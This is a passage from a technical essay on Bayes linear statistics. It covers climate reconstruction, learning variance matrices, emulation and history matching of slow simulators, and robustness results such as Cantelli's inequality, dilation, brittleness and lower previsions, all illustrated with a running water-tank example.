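Rougier and colleagues introduced this idea in 2013 for climate simulators, which, like gauges with shared errors, have some errors in common. Astfalck, Williamson and colleagues (2023), in *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction*, used it to estimate sea temperatures and sea ice around 21,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age. They treated 13 simulations as exchangeable and the real climate as co-exchangeable with them. With the variances they chose, the simulations removed all but 1/14 of the uncertainty about M for sea temperature, but none of the uncertainty about U. To reduce the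 uncertainty about U, they adjusted again using temperatures inferred from sediment cores. The cores implied colder water off the west coasts of continents, where climate models tend to underestimate how much cold water rises from the deep.

They then ran an ice-sheet model 25 times, once with the average of existing simulations and 24 times with temperatures and sea ice drawn from their own plausible range. The height of the ice varied by 5–10%. Both the average and every existing simulation fell outside the plausible range. This is weaker evidence against the simulations than it may seem, because the range allows three standard deviations in each direction, and a map with 4,145 grid points has many directions in which a simulation can exceed that limit.

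The judgement of exchangeability is also debatable. Astfalck and colleagues tried to make it reasonable by choosing one simulation from each modelling group, but they made an exception for the model HadCM3, which supplied three of the 13. Those three probably resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, in which case not all pairs of simulations would have the same covariance.

### Scatter that the update ignores

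Suppose four gauges read 12.8, 12.9, 13.1 and 13.2, and another four read 10, 12, 14 and 16. Both sets average 13, so both give an adjusted expectation of 12.82 with an adjusted variance of 0.235, although most people would trust the second set less.

The problem shows up in the discrepancy, which is 2.2 for the first set and 22 for the second, against an expected 4. But the estimate and its variance aren't adjusted for the discrepancy. The woman with normal distributions would have the same difficulty if she were certain of her error variance, so the linear rule isn't the only cause. The person also stated a residual variance of 1 and didn't allow for learning that it was wrong.

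To learn about the residual variance, they can treat squared residuals as data. If they judge the squares to be second-order exchangeable as well, the representation theorem applies again:

Rᵢ² = V + Uᵢ

V is the long-run average of the squared residuals, and Uᵢ is the part specific to reading i. The mean of V is 1, the residual variance already stated. The person must also state variances for V and Uᵢ, which requires beliefs about fourth powers of the residuals that few people have.

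Wilkinson usually takes them from the normal distribution, for which the variance of a squared residual is twice the square of its mean. He warns that any such automatic rule is only a crude approximation to what a person believes. It is wrong for the man with the valve, who knows that his gauge is always off by exactly 1, so his squared residuals have zero variance.

For the four gauges, suppose the person gives V a standard deviation of 0.5 and accepts the normal rule. The residuals themselves are unknown, but the sample variance s² (the sum of the squared deviations divided by n − 1) depends only on them. It has mean 1, covariance 0.25 with V, and variance 0.25 + 2 × 1.25/3 = 1.08. The updating equation gives

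E_D[V] = 1 + (0.25/1.08)(s² − 1)

The closely spaced readings have s² = 0.03, which lowers the residual variance to 0.78. The scattered ones have s² = 6.67, which raises it to 2.31. Putting these values back into the formulas for M gives 12.86 with a variance of 0.19 for the first set, and 12.62 with a variance of 0.50 for the second. The scattered readings now change the person's estimate less and leave the person less certain. This two-step method still understates the person's uncertainty, because it treats the revised residual variance as exact.

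### Variance matrices

With several quantities, the squares and products of the residuals form a matrix, and the number of beliefs grows quickly. Wilkinson's thesis uses weekly sales of six shampoo brands as an example. Their variance matrix has 21 distinct entries, which have 231 variances and covariances of their own.

Wilkinson and Goldstein addressed this problem in *Bayes linear adjustment for variance matrices* (1995), and extended their approach to time series in *Bayes linear covariance matrix adjustment for multivariate dynamic linear models*. They treat a matrix as one vector. The inner product of two matrices is the expected sum of the products of their matching entries, and the adjusted matrix is again a projection. In the simplest version, it is a weighted average of the prior matrix and the sample matrix, with the same weight for every entry.

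Wilkinson applied this to 34 first-year mathematics students at Durham, using their A-level results, their Christmas exams and their average at the end of the year. He also tried giving each entry its own weight, and letting each entry draw on all the others. The variances came out as follows:

| | A-levels | Christmas exams | End-of-year average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 7.98 | 100.00 | 56.26 |
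| Sample | 8.28 | 258.26 | 178.30 |
| One weight for the whole matrix | 8.08 | 151.65 | 96.08 |
| A weight for each entry | 8.04 | 159.21 | 98.90 |
| Each entry draws on all others | 8.30 | 156.79 | 92.04 |

The single weight was about a third, and the more laborious versions changed the variances only slightly. The prior beliefs look like a bigger problem. Wilkinson had given the end-of-year variance a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of 10, but the sample value was 178. He calculates that the squared change in the matrix was only 1.63 times what he had expected, and does not see this as a serious warning. But he makes an arithmetic slip in taking the distance between the sample and prior matrices to be 51.75. The entries he lists give about 252, which makes the ratio nearly 40. His own diagram of the adjustment also indicates a conflict.

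A single weight between 0 and 1 always gives a valid variance matrix, since a weighted average of two valid matrices is valid, but separate weights for the variances and covariances may give an invalid one. Suppose two quantities each have a prior variance of 1 and their prior covariance is 0.9, while the sample variances are both 0.2 and the sample covariance is 0.1. If the sample values get a weight of 0.5 for the variances and 0.1 for the covariance, the adjusted variances are 0.6 and the adjusted covariance is 0.82, which implies an impossible correlation of 1.37. Wilkinson treats such a result mainly as a sign that the beliefs, the data or the choice of weights need another look, though one can also replace the matrix with the nearest valid one.

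### Cola sales and corroding pipes

Many time series drift in level and so are not exchangeable, but the squares of the random shocks that drive them may still be exchangeable. Wilkinson (2018), in *Bayes linear variance adjustment for time series*, uses this to analyse 200 days of cola sales at an English wholesale depot. He takes differences of the daily changes in sales to cancel the level and trend, then uses the squares of these differences as data. To learn the variances, he needs to specify only six more prior values.

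The variance of the day-to-day error rose from 25 to 171, although Wilkinson had given it a standard deviation of only 5. He reads this as a warning about his prior beliefs. With the original variances, far more than 5% of the sales fell outside the two-standard-deviation forecast intervals. The wider intervals from the new variances fitted much better, but he had learned those variances from the same 200 days, so the better fit is weak evidence that they would forecast new sales well.

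Randell and colleagues modelled 64 pipe welds on an offshore platform over 83 months with much less data, only 174 measurements of wall thickness in total. To pool these data, they judged the squared shocks exchangeable over time for each weld, and the resulting variances exchangeable across welds. In 50 simulated systems where the true standard deviation of the shocks was 0.1, their linear estimates averaged the equivalent of 0.099.

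On the real platform, learning the variances shortened the predicted life of one weld by about 20 months, mainly because the standard deviation of local corrosion, the variation between spots on the same weld, rose from 0.1 to 0.4. The linear update contributed little, as it left the variance of the general shocks at its prior value. Inspectors record only the thinnest spot, and a minimum is not a linear function of the thicknesses, so Randell and colleagues could not update the local corrosion variance linearly. Instead, they tried a range of values and kept the one that brought the discrepancy of the data closest to what they expected.

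## Use in practice, 1996 to 2026: computer models and the weighing of Bayesian analyses

Bayes linear methods are now most commonly used to study slow computer simulators. A simulator takes inputs x, such as the properties of the rock in an oil field, and calculates outputs f(x), such as the pressure in each well. One run can take hours or days, so the user can try only a few of the possible inputs. The output at an untried input is a random quantity in de Finetti's sense, because it is a definite number that nobody knows yet, and running the simulator would settle a bet on it.

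There is one such quantity for every possible input, so a full probability measure would have to cover whole functions. Covariances are easier to supply because one rule can generate them all. A user who judges that similar inputs give similar outputs can let the covariance fall as the inputs move apart.

P. S. Craig, Goldstein and colleagues developed this approach for oil reservoirs in papers from 1996 and 1997. Oil engineers call adjusting a simulator's inputs until it reproduces a reservoir's recorded production and pressure "history matching". They often stop at the first good match, whereas Goldstein's group looked for every set of inputs that could give an acceptable one. According to *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (2020), the papers that introduced this kind of history matching for computationally demanding models used Bayes linear statistics.

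### Simulating the tank

Suppose a slow program calculates how full the tank will be after a storm. Its one unknown input is the roof area x that drains into the tank, which is between 0 and 10 square metres. The person gives the program's output a mean of 10 and a variance of 4 at every area. They give the outputs at two areas x and x′ a correlation of exp(−(x − x′)²/16), which is 0.94 for areas one square metre apart and 0.11 for areas six square metres apart.

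They run the program at 2 and 8 square metres, and it returns levels of 7 and 12. These two outputs are now the data D, and the updating equations predict the output at any other area. For 5 square metres, each run gets a weight of 0.515, so

E_D[f(5)] = 10 + 0.515 × (−3) + 0.515 × 2 = 9.48

with an adjusted variance of 1.65. Statisticians call a set of predictions like this an emulator. It takes a tiny fraction of a second to evaluate, and it also gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

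After the storm, the gauge reads z = 13. Two kinds of error separate this reading from the program's output, even at the right area x*:

y = f(x*) + ε

z = y + e

Here y is the true level, e is the gauge's error and ε is the model discrepancy, the error that remains in the program at its best input. The person gives e variance 1, as before. They give ε variance 0.25, because the program ignores evaporation. The implausibility of an area x compares the prediction with the reading, in units of the combined standard deviation:

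I(x)² = (E_D[f(x)] − z)² / (var_D[f(x)] + var[ε] + var[e])

For 5 square metres, it is 3.52/√2.90, or 2.06. The usual rule is to discard any input with an implausibility above 3.

| Roof area | Predicted level | Adjusted variance | Implausibility after two runs | After a third run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.51 | 1.56 | 3.27 | discarded |
| 2 | 7.00 | 0 | 5.37 | discarded |
| 4 | 8.33 | 1.24 | 2.96 | 4.47 |
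| 5 | 9.48 | 1.65 | 2.06 | 3.36 |
| 6 | 10.63 | 1.24 | 1.50 | 2.18 |
| 8 | 12.00 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 11.76 | 1.56 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The first two runs rule out the smallest areas. The person then makes a third run at 4 square metres, one of the remaining areas, and gets a level of 8. This rules out 4, and also 5, where the predicted level falls to 9.11 and its variance to 0.09. Practitioners use the term "wave" for each round of making runs and discarding inputs. They usually stop when the emulator's variance is small compared with the other two variances, because further runs would then make little difference.

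A low implausibility does not mean a good match. The predicted level for an area of 10 is further from the reading than the one for an area of 8, but 10 has the lower implausibility because the person has not run the program there and is less sure of the output. This is why practitioners call the remaining inputs "non-implausible".

The table also shows a weakness of this simple emulator. It predicts a higher level for a roof area of 0 than for 2, because predictions drift back towards the prior mean of 10 away from the runs. A smaller roof can't collect more rain, but the person left that out of the specification. Real emulators usually include a trend:

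f(x) = β₁g₁(x) + … + βₚgₚ(x) + u(x)

The g's are chosen functions such as x and x², the β's are unknown coefficients, and u(x) is a local deviation with covariances like those above. In *Galaxy Formation* (2010), Vernon, Goldstein and Bower prefer to put as much as possible into the trend, partly because experts can check it against the physics.

### Why discarding is easier than fitting

The user needs only a mean and a variance for the mismatch to discard an input, and the Bayes linear approach supplies both. The user can also start with the outputs that are easiest to predict. An input that fails badly on one output is discarded, however well it matches the others.

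Working in waves also saves simulator runs. *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation* (2010) explains that an emulator accurate over the whole input space would need an infeasible number of runs. The simulator's output is smoother over a smaller region, so a simple trend captures more of it.

History matching can also rule out every input, which would suggest a fault in the simulator, the data or the stated uncertainties. Methods that calculate a posterior distribution for the best input always return one, even if no input matches the data. *Uncertainty quantification for computer models with spatial output using calibration-optimal bases* (2018) counts this difference as an advantage of history matching, because the search for inputs also tests whether the model is fit for purpose.

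### The three-sigma rule

The cut-off of 3 comes from a result that Friedrich Pukelsheim published in 1994. If a quantity has a continuous distribution with a single peak, the probability that it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean is less than 5%, even if the distribution is very skewed. For a normal distribution, the probability is 0.3%.

Assuming a single peak goes beyond means and variances, because it restricts the shape of the distribution. Without that assumption, the probability can be as high as 1/9, or about 11%. A quantity reaches this limit if it equals its mean with probability 8/9 and otherwise lies exactly three standard deviations above or below. The assumption is mild for most measurement errors, but the man with the valve could not make it about his tank, because he expects the water to be at one of two levels.

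The 5% also applies to one output at a time. With eleven outputs, the chance of wrongly discarding the best input could be as high as 54%, though with normal errors it would be at most 3%. In their first waves, Vernon and colleagues ignored each input's highest implausibility and set limits on the second and third highest. They did this to avoid discarding a good input because of one inaccurate emulator, but it also gives some protection against the risk that accumulates across outputs.

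### Oil wells, galaxies and particle collisions

Goldstein describes how Energy SciTech Limited, the firm through which oil companies obtained his group's software, matched a simulator to an oil field with 650 wells. The simulator divided the field into more than a million cells, each with unknown properties. One person had spent a year finding the previous best match. Starting from scratch, the software took 32 four-hour runs, or just over five days of computing, to find a match that was four times better by the oil company's own measure.

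This is a supplier's account of a success, and Goldstein gives no details of the field or how success was measured. It is evidence that the method can beat manual tuning, but a full Bayesian emulator might have done equally well.

Galform, a simulator from Durham University, models the formation of about a million galaxies. It has 17 uncertain inputs, such as the rate at which cold gas turns into stars, and one run takes about 20 hours of processor time. Trying every combination of just a high and a low value for each input would take 131,072 runs, or about 300 years on one processor. Vernon and colleagues wanted to find all the combinations of input values for which the simulated numbers of bright and faint galaxies match those astronomers observe.

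None of the first 993 runs was acceptable. Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2014), in a shorter paper also called *Galaxy Formation*, summarise the search:

| Wave | Runs | Outputs emulated | Input space remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 993 | 7 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 1,414 | 11 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1,620 | 11 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2,011 | 11 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 2,000 | none | 0.039% |

The fifth wave used the simulator itself, without an emulator, as a check. Of its 2,000 runs, 306 (15%) met a stricter cut-off of 2.5 and matched the observations better than any run the cosmologists had found before. The last fall in the table, from 0.26% to 0.039%, reflects that 15%, so part of the fall comes from the stricter cut-off.

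Which inputs count as acceptable depends on the model discrepancy. Richard Bower, the cosmologist on the team, had to judge how far Galform would differ from the real universe even at its best inputs, and the team tested how sensitive the results were to his judgement. In the tank example, raising the discrepancy variance from 0.25 to 4 would lower the implausibility of a 2-square-metre roof from 5.4 to 2.7, so the person could no longer rule out that roof size.

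*Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, a recent application in particle physics, uses the method on two rival models of how quarks and gluons turn into the particles that detectors record. The models have 19 and 23 unknown inputs and are matched to 432 measurements from experiments at the Large Electron–Positron Collider. Physicists usually look for a single best fit and describe the uncertainty by an ellipsoid around it. This can miss a separate region that fits equally well, whereas history matching keeps every region it can't rule out.

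Each wave used 800 runs. The team built the emulators from 300 runs for one model and 350 for the other, and kept the rest to check the predictions. They needed emulators for only 50 to 70 outputs in each wave, because neighbouring measurements behave alike. They also had to allow for random variation between runs, which for about 8% of the measurements was larger than the measurement error.

### Where the numbers come from

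In these studies, few of the means and covariances are beliefs that anyone held before seeing the runs. Vernon and colleagues fitted their trends and variances to the Galform runs, then used the same runs as data in the updating equations. Using the runs twice can make an emulator overconfident, so they tested its predictions against 200 extra runs in each wave.

Some analyses also use probability distributions at this stage. The particle physics team chose how quickly correlation falls with distance by maximising a posterior density, and *Bayes Linear Emulation of Simulator Networks* uses maximum likelihood for the same purpose. Both methods need a likelihood, and therefore a distribution. The update itself uses only means, variances and covariances, but some of them depend on the assumed distribution.

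*Bayes Linear Emulation of Simulator Networks* also has an example in which the emulator passes its checks but predicts poorly. The emulator is built from only eight runs of an erratic function. The true output mostly stays within three standard deviations of the prediction, but the predictions are far off and the intervals are wide. The remedy is to split the function into two simpler steps and emulate each one.

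### Comparisons with full Bayesian analyses

The success of history matching shows that means and covariances are enough for this task, and that the calculations remain practical with thousands of runs. It is not evidence that expectation is a better starting point than probability because, as with the gauge, a Bayesian who used normal distributions with the same means and covariances would get the same predictions and variances, and so would discard the same inputs.

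A full Bayesian analysis can do more, as Vernon and colleagues accept, because it gives a probability distribution over the inputs that remain. They wrote in 2010 that a comparison for Galform would be interesting but technically very challenging, partly because each wave leaves a region with a complicated shape. In 2014 they expected that fully probabilistic methods could have found similar matches "with considerably more effort". This prediction is plausible, but it comes from advocates of the Bayes linear approach.

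In *Bayesian uncertainty analysis for complex systems biology models*, Vernon et al. (2016) also object that the posterior distribution can be sensitive to details of the likelihood, but history matching is itself sensitive to the discrepancy variance and the cut-off. *Understanding Hormonal Crosstalk in Arabidopsis Root Development via Emulation and History Matching* (2018) cites a direct comparison by McKinley and colleagues, but it compares history matching with approximate Bayesian computation, a substitute for the full Bayesian calculation.

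In an application outside computer models, Wilson and Farrow directly compared their method, based on Bayes linear kinematics, with a full Bayesian analysis of the same leukaemia survival data. Both used the same prior means, variances and covariances, but the full analysis also assumed normal priors for the coefficients. The full analysis took about twenty minutes on a desktop computer, while their method took about two seconds. For the last time period, the full analysis gave noticeably lower posterior means. The comparison does not establish which estimates were closer to the truth, or how much of the difference came from the normal priors.

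### Treating Bayesian analyses as data

The linear rule can also help someone who has done a full Bayesian analysis but doesn't believe all of it. A complex statistical model contains many choices that its user made for convenience. Williamson and Goldstein (2015), in *Posterior Belief Assessment*, propose running several analyses with different choices and treating their posterior means as data. If G is the list of these means and y is the quantity of interest, the combined estimate is the adjusted expectation E_G[y].

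Suppose an analyst has two analyses of the tank, one with normal distributions and one with a valve, which give posterior means of 12.4 and 12.0. Before the gauge was read, she expected both posterior means to be 10. She gave each a variance of 3.2 and a covariance of 3 with the level, and gave the two means a covariance of 2.8 with each other. The equations for the weights reduce to 3.2b + 2.8b = 3, so each analysis gets a weight of b = 0.5. Her estimate is 12.2, with an expected squared error of 4 − 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 1. If she had adopted the first analysis, her expected squared error would have been 4 + 3.2 − 2 × 3 = 1.2.

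Williamson and Goldstein prove that the combined estimate is never expected to be further from y than the original analysis, because the original analysis is itself one of the possible linear combinations, with a weight of 1 on that analysis and 0 on the others. If the analyst accepts temporal sure preference, she also expects the combined estimate to be at least as close to the mean she will eventually hold as the original analysis is. These are her own expectations, so they depend on the covariances she states.

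Bayesian model averaging, the more familiar way to combine analyses, gives each model a probability of being true. Williamson and Goldstein reject it for such problems because it assumes that one of the models is true, and they are sure that none is. Their method replaces those probabilities with means and covariances for the analyses' results. These means and covariances are hard to judge directly, so Williamson and Goldstein suggest estimating them by simulation. The user draws a possible value of y, generates data from it, runs every analysis on those data and repeats the process many times.

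Their example is the ocean simulator NEMO, which they ran 400 times, at about 45 hours a run. They used observed temperatures at four depths to estimate the global mean temperature at about 1,405 metres, setting aside the observation at that depth. They could have produced an unlimited number of analyses by varying the trends, correlation functions and beliefs about model discrepancy. They sorted these analyses into six classes, treated those within each class as second-order exchangeable, and ran 72 of them. To estimate the covariances, they repeated shorter versions of all 72 on 13,000 simulated data sets, which took a day on a cluster of 1,000 processor cores.

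The original analysis gave 2.951°C, and the combined estimate was 2.921°C. Williamson and Goldstein report that the extra analyses reduced the adjusted variance by 14%, from 0.0262 to 0.0226. (They print the two variances in the reverse order, which is a mistake because adding data can't increase an adjusted variance.) The estimate moved by only a fifth of a standard deviation, which they take as a sign that the original answer was robust.

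The weights in the combined estimate are less reassuring. One class of analyses has a weight of 1.14 and another −0.84, and all the weights sum to about 2.1. Negative weights are legitimate in a linear estimate, but large weights of opposite sign often mean that the data nearly duplicate each other, as with the two gauge records. In that case, small errors in the estimated covariances could change the weights considerably.

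Williamson and Goldstein present the example as an illustration, for which no oceanographer stated beliefs about the temperature. They drew the simulated temperatures from the analyses themselves, so the 14% reduction depends on the assumptions of those analyses. When they report the result, they compare the two estimates with each other but not with the temperature they had set aside.

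## What the stated means and variances imply by themselves: bounds and lower previsions, to 2022

The three-sigma rule in history matching assumes a distribution with a single peak, which goes beyond the stated means and variances. If a person assumes nothing more than those means and variances, many distributions fit their beliefs, and they are committed only to conclusions that hold under all of them. Some of these conclusions are useful before the data arrive, but almost none remain afterwards.

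### Cantelli's inequality

If X has mean μ and variance σ², then for any positive k

P(X ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²)

This is Cantelli's inequality, published in 1928 by Francesco Paolo Cantelli, though it goes back to work by Chebyshev in 1874. To prove it, take any number t that is zero or more and consider the quantity

((X − μ + t)/(k + t))²

It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever X ≥ μ + k. Its expectation is therefore at least the probability of that event, so

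P(X ≥ μ + k) ≤ (σ² + t²)/(k + t)²

Setting t = σ²/k makes the right side as small as possible and gives the inequality.

For the tank, the probability that the level is 15 or more is at most 4/(4 + 25), or 13.8%. Suppose someone with the stated mean and variance would pay 20p for a ticket that pays £1 if the level is at least 15. An opponent could sell them that ticket and buy a second ticket from them for 13.8p that pays (X − 9.2)²/33.64 pounds. The second ticket always pays at least as much as the first, so the person would lose at least 6p.

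No smaller bound is possible without further information. If the level is 15 with probability 4/29 and 9.2 otherwise, its mean is 10, its variance is 4 and its probability of being at least 15 equals the bound. The woman who assumes normal distributions would put that probability at only 0.6%.

The gap widens further from the mean. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, calculate that the highest probability a mean and variance allow for a deviation of more than six standard deviations, in either direction, is about 14 million times the probability under a normal distribution. They concede that anyone with a moderate amount of data from a distribution that reaches this bound would notice that it was not normal. But a distribution with a normal-looking middle and fat tails is harder to detect.

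Cantelli's inequality also applies to the error of the adjusted expectation, which has mean 0 and variance 0.8. Before reading the gauge, the person can say that the level has at most a one in six chance of exceeding the adjusted expectation by 2 centimetres or more.

### The smallest worst-case error

The linear rule also has the smallest possible worst-case expected squared error. Its expected squared error depends only on the stated means, variances and covariance, so it is 0.8 under every distribution that fits them. The woman's distribution is one of these, and under it no rule for turning a reading into an estimate has an expected squared error below 0.8. Every rule's worst case is therefore at least 0.8.

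The man with the valve, for example, would estimate 8 for any reading below 10 and 12 for any reading above 10. This rule is never wrong under his distribution, but its expected squared error under the woman's is 2.29.

The argument depends on measuring error by its square and on including a normal distribution among the candidates. If the quantities have logical limits, they cannot be normally distributed, and another rule may have a smaller worst-case error.

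### After the reading, any answer is possible

Both guarantees hold only on average over the readings that might occur. Once the gauge reads 13, the person wants a guarantee for that reading, and the stated numbers imply none.

To see why, pick any level x and give a small probability ε to the combination of level x and reading 13. Then arrange the remaining probability so that the overall means, variances and covariance stay as stated. With r = ε/(1 − ε), the rest must have

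mean level 10 − r(x − 10), mean reading 10 − 3r

variance of the level (4 − r(x − 10)²)/(1 − ε)

variance of the reading (5 − 9r)/(1 − ε)

covariance (4 − 3r(x − 10))/(1 − ε)

When ε is small, these are close to the original numbers. They form a valid variance matrix, and many distributions have them. If we choose one that gives no probability to a reading of 13, the level must be x whenever the reading is 13.

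Here is a complete distribution of this kind, with x = 0 and ε = 0.001:

| Level | Reading | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.62 | 12.23 | 0.24975 |
| 11.01 | 12.23 | 0.24975 |
| 9.01 | 7.76 | 0.24975 |
| 7.40 | 7.76 | 0.24975 |
| 0 | 13 | 0.001 |

After rounding, both means are 10, the variances are 4 and 5, and the covariance is 4. Someone with these beliefs thinks that, one time in a thousand, the tank runs dry and the gauge sticks at 13. If the gauge reads 13, they become certain by Bayes' theorem that the tank is empty. They would reach the same conclusion after learning only that the reading was between 12.5 and 13.5.

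Other choices of x work the same way. The conditional expectation can be anything from 0 to 20 if the tank is 20 centimetres deep, and could be any number if the level had no limits. This is consistent with the expected squared error of 0.8, because an error of 12.4 centimetres one time in a thousand contributes only 0.15 to it.

The range becomes narrower if the person also states a probability p for the reading of 13. No combination of level and reading can have a negative variance in the remaining distribution, and this requires

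(x − 12.4)² ≤ 0.8 × ((1 − p)/p − 1.8)

| Probability of a reading of 13 | Possible conditional expectations of the level |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0 to 20 (limited only by the tank) |
| 0.01 | 3.6 to 20 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 to 15.4 |
| 0.2 | 11.1 to 13.7 |
| 5/14 | 12.4 |

The woman gives a probability of about 0.07 to readings that round to 13. Cantelli's inequality allows p to be at most 5/14, and at that value the Bayes linear answer is the only one possible. Ignoring the tank's limits, the range is centred on 12.4 for every p. This modestly favours 12.4, but she had to state a probability to get any range narrower than the tank's limits.

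### Dilation

Before the reading, every distribution that fits the stated beliefs gives the level a mean of exactly 10. Afterwards, the same distributions give means from 0 to 20, whatever the gauge shows. Statisticians call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it under that name in 1993.

A coin gives a simpler example. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. A sealed envelope contains a card marked "heads" or "tails", and you have no idea how likely each marking is. The probability of heads is 1/2. A friend then looks at both and reports that they match. If p is the probability that the card is marked "heads", the probability of a match is 1/2 whatever p is, so

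P(heads | match) = (p/2)/(1/2) = p

Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, so could the new probability of heads. If the friend had reported a mismatch, the new probability would have been 1 − p, which has the same range. So you know in advance that either report will replace a precise probability with the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Brittleness

Specifying more moments does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan study someone who wants to learn the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. This person has a prior over all such distributions and sees independent draws from the true one, each measured to within a small distance δ.

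Suppose the person has stated a full joint prior distribution for the first k moments and considers every prior that agrees with it. Owhadi and colleagues prove that, for any k and any number of observed draws, the lowest and highest posterior expectations of the mean approach 0 and 1 as δ shrinks.

The result concerns the limit of very fine measurement. For a single draw and a uniform prior on the moments, Owhadi and colleagues give an explicit bound, under which the highest posterior expectation is at least

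1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

With two moments, the bound guarantees a value of 0.9 only if δ is below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is far finer than most instruments can measure. The range might already be wide at much larger δ, but the bound does not prove it.

A second theorem concerns small changes to a model. In the accompanying example, the single observation is 1/2, and an unknown parameter between 0 and 1 determines its distribution. The altered model is almost identical to the original, except in a narrow interval around 1/2, where the density is a billion times lower unless the parameter is at least 0.999. The observation therefore almost rules out parameter values below 0.999, and the posterior expectation of the mean rises from 1/2 to nearly 1. The stuck gauge works in the same way, because the observed reading is impossible unless the tank is empty.

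### Replies to the brittleness results

One objection is that these priors are designed around the data. For example, people would consider the possibility that a gauge sticks at exactly 13 only after it reads 13. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in any sensitivity analysis depends on the data, so the objection would count against all such analyses. That answer is fair for someone who wants a guarantee over the whole set of priors, but it gives much less reason to distrust someone who has a considered prior and does not believe in the notch.

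Another objection is that the worst priors make the observed data very improbable. Owhadi and colleagues tested this by requiring each candidate distribution to make the data at most α times more or less probable than a reference distribution does. In their example, the quantity of interest is the chance that a draw exceeds 3/4, and its highest prior value is 1/2. With α = 1, every candidate makes the data equally probable, so the highest value after updating is still 1/2 and the person learns nothing. It rises to 0.8 with α = 2 and to 0.99 with α = 10. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, and ask whether Bayesian inference needs a stability condition that nobody has yet found.

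Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, supplied a partial answer. Let Z be the average of the likelihood over the prior, with the likelihood scaled so that its highest value is 1. Sprungk measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event, and proves that

distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors

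If two priors are 0.001 apart and Z is 0.1, their posteriors are at most 0.02 apart. If Z is 0.001, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no distance can exceed 1. In *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, Cvetković and Lie (2025) also prove lower bounds and conclude that posteriors do in general become more sensitive as Z falls to zero, so the bound's weakness at small Z is not an artefact of the proof.

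Sprungk explains that his theorem does not contradict the brittleness results. In the example with the notch, two models count as close if they give similar probabilities overall to the data that might have occurred, even if they differ greatly at the observed data. His theorem requires them to be close there. He also points out that priors sharing finitely many moments can be far apart. The theorem therefore does not help someone who has stated only means, variances and covariances.

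Another remedy, proposed by Miller and Dunson in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015), is to condition only on the event that the data resemble those observed. In a common case, this roughly amounts to raising the likelihood to a fractional power. Whether it gives robust answers in general was still an open question in 2017, according to *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors*. Giving up Bayesian methods would not necessarily help, because ordinary statistical estimators have a similar instability, as *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) notes.

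Partly stated beliefs can still give useful answers if the person also specifies how the data arise. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who states only a few probabilities for a program's failure rate, but accepts that each use of the program fails independently at that rate. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most one in a thousand. Before any tests, the lowest probability of 100 successes in a row that fits this belief is 0.81. After 1,000 uses without a failure, their formula raises this bound to 0.90. These results depend heavily on the independence assumption, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from it changed the conclusions significantly.

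### Where 12.4 comes from

The person with the tank has not specified the distribution of the gauge's errors or the probability of the reading. Any called-off price from 0 to 20 for the level, given a reading of 13, is therefore coherent with what they have stated, so coherence alone does not determine the value 12.4.

A person can commit to a linear rule before the reading, and the worst-case argument gives them some reason to do so. They can also adopt temporal sure preference, which rules out every other linear rule.

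### Lower previsions

Someone who finds both options arbitrary can report a range instead. Peter Williams, in notes written at the University of Sussex in 1975, and Peter Walley, in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, developed a theory of prices for this purpose. Their theory drops de Finetti's requirement that a person buy and sell at the same price.

The lower prevision of X is the highest price at which the person will buy X, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which they will sell it. Strictly, their commitment covers only prices slightly better for them than these. Selling X is the same as buying −X, so the upper prevision of X is minus the lower prevision of −X. For example, someone might buy a ticket on the water level for up to £9, sell it for £11 or more, and decline to trade in between.

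A lower prevision avoids sure loss if no combination of the purchases it commits a person to is certain to lose money. It is coherent if it also meets three conditions for all the quantities considered. The buying price must be at least the lowest possible value of the quantity. Doubling a payout must double its price. The price of a sum must be at least the sum of the separate prices, and can be higher because risks can cancel. If two tanks share a fixed 20 centimetres of water, a person might pay only £9 for a ticket on either level but £20 for both.

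The stated prices determine the natural extension, which gives every other quantity the highest price at which the person is already committed to buy it. For ranges, this is the counterpart of the fundamental theorem of prevision. A further theorem states that every coherent lower prevision is the minimum of a set of ordinary previsions, which connects the natural extension with the earlier calculations. For the person with the tank, the level has lower and upper previsions of 10, and the event that it is 15 or more has a lower prevision of 0 and an upper prevision of at most 0.138.

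Walley's usual rule for learning also uses called-off bets. It gives the lowest and highest conditional expectations in the set, so after a reading of 13 it returns the range from 0 to 20. This range accurately reflects what the stated beliefs imply, but it discards everything the person thought they had learned from the gauge.

### Future prices without possible worlds

De Finetti's previsions are a special case of lower previsions, so one can ask whether Goldstein's argument about time also works for ranges. In 2013 Troffaes and Goldstein treated future beliefs as functions on a set of possible worlds, though they acknowledged that nobody could specify this set in full. In 2022 they followed Williams in removing the set, and replaced it with a bounding operator.

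The operator, written sup, takes a quantity and returns the upper limit that the person regards as logically certain. For the tank, sup(X) = 20, and the lower limit is −sup(−X) = 0. If the reading can also be anything from 0 to 20, and the person sees no logical connection between reading and level, then sup(D − X) = 20. If they know that the gauge never reads more than 3 centimetres too high, they can set sup(D − X) to 3.

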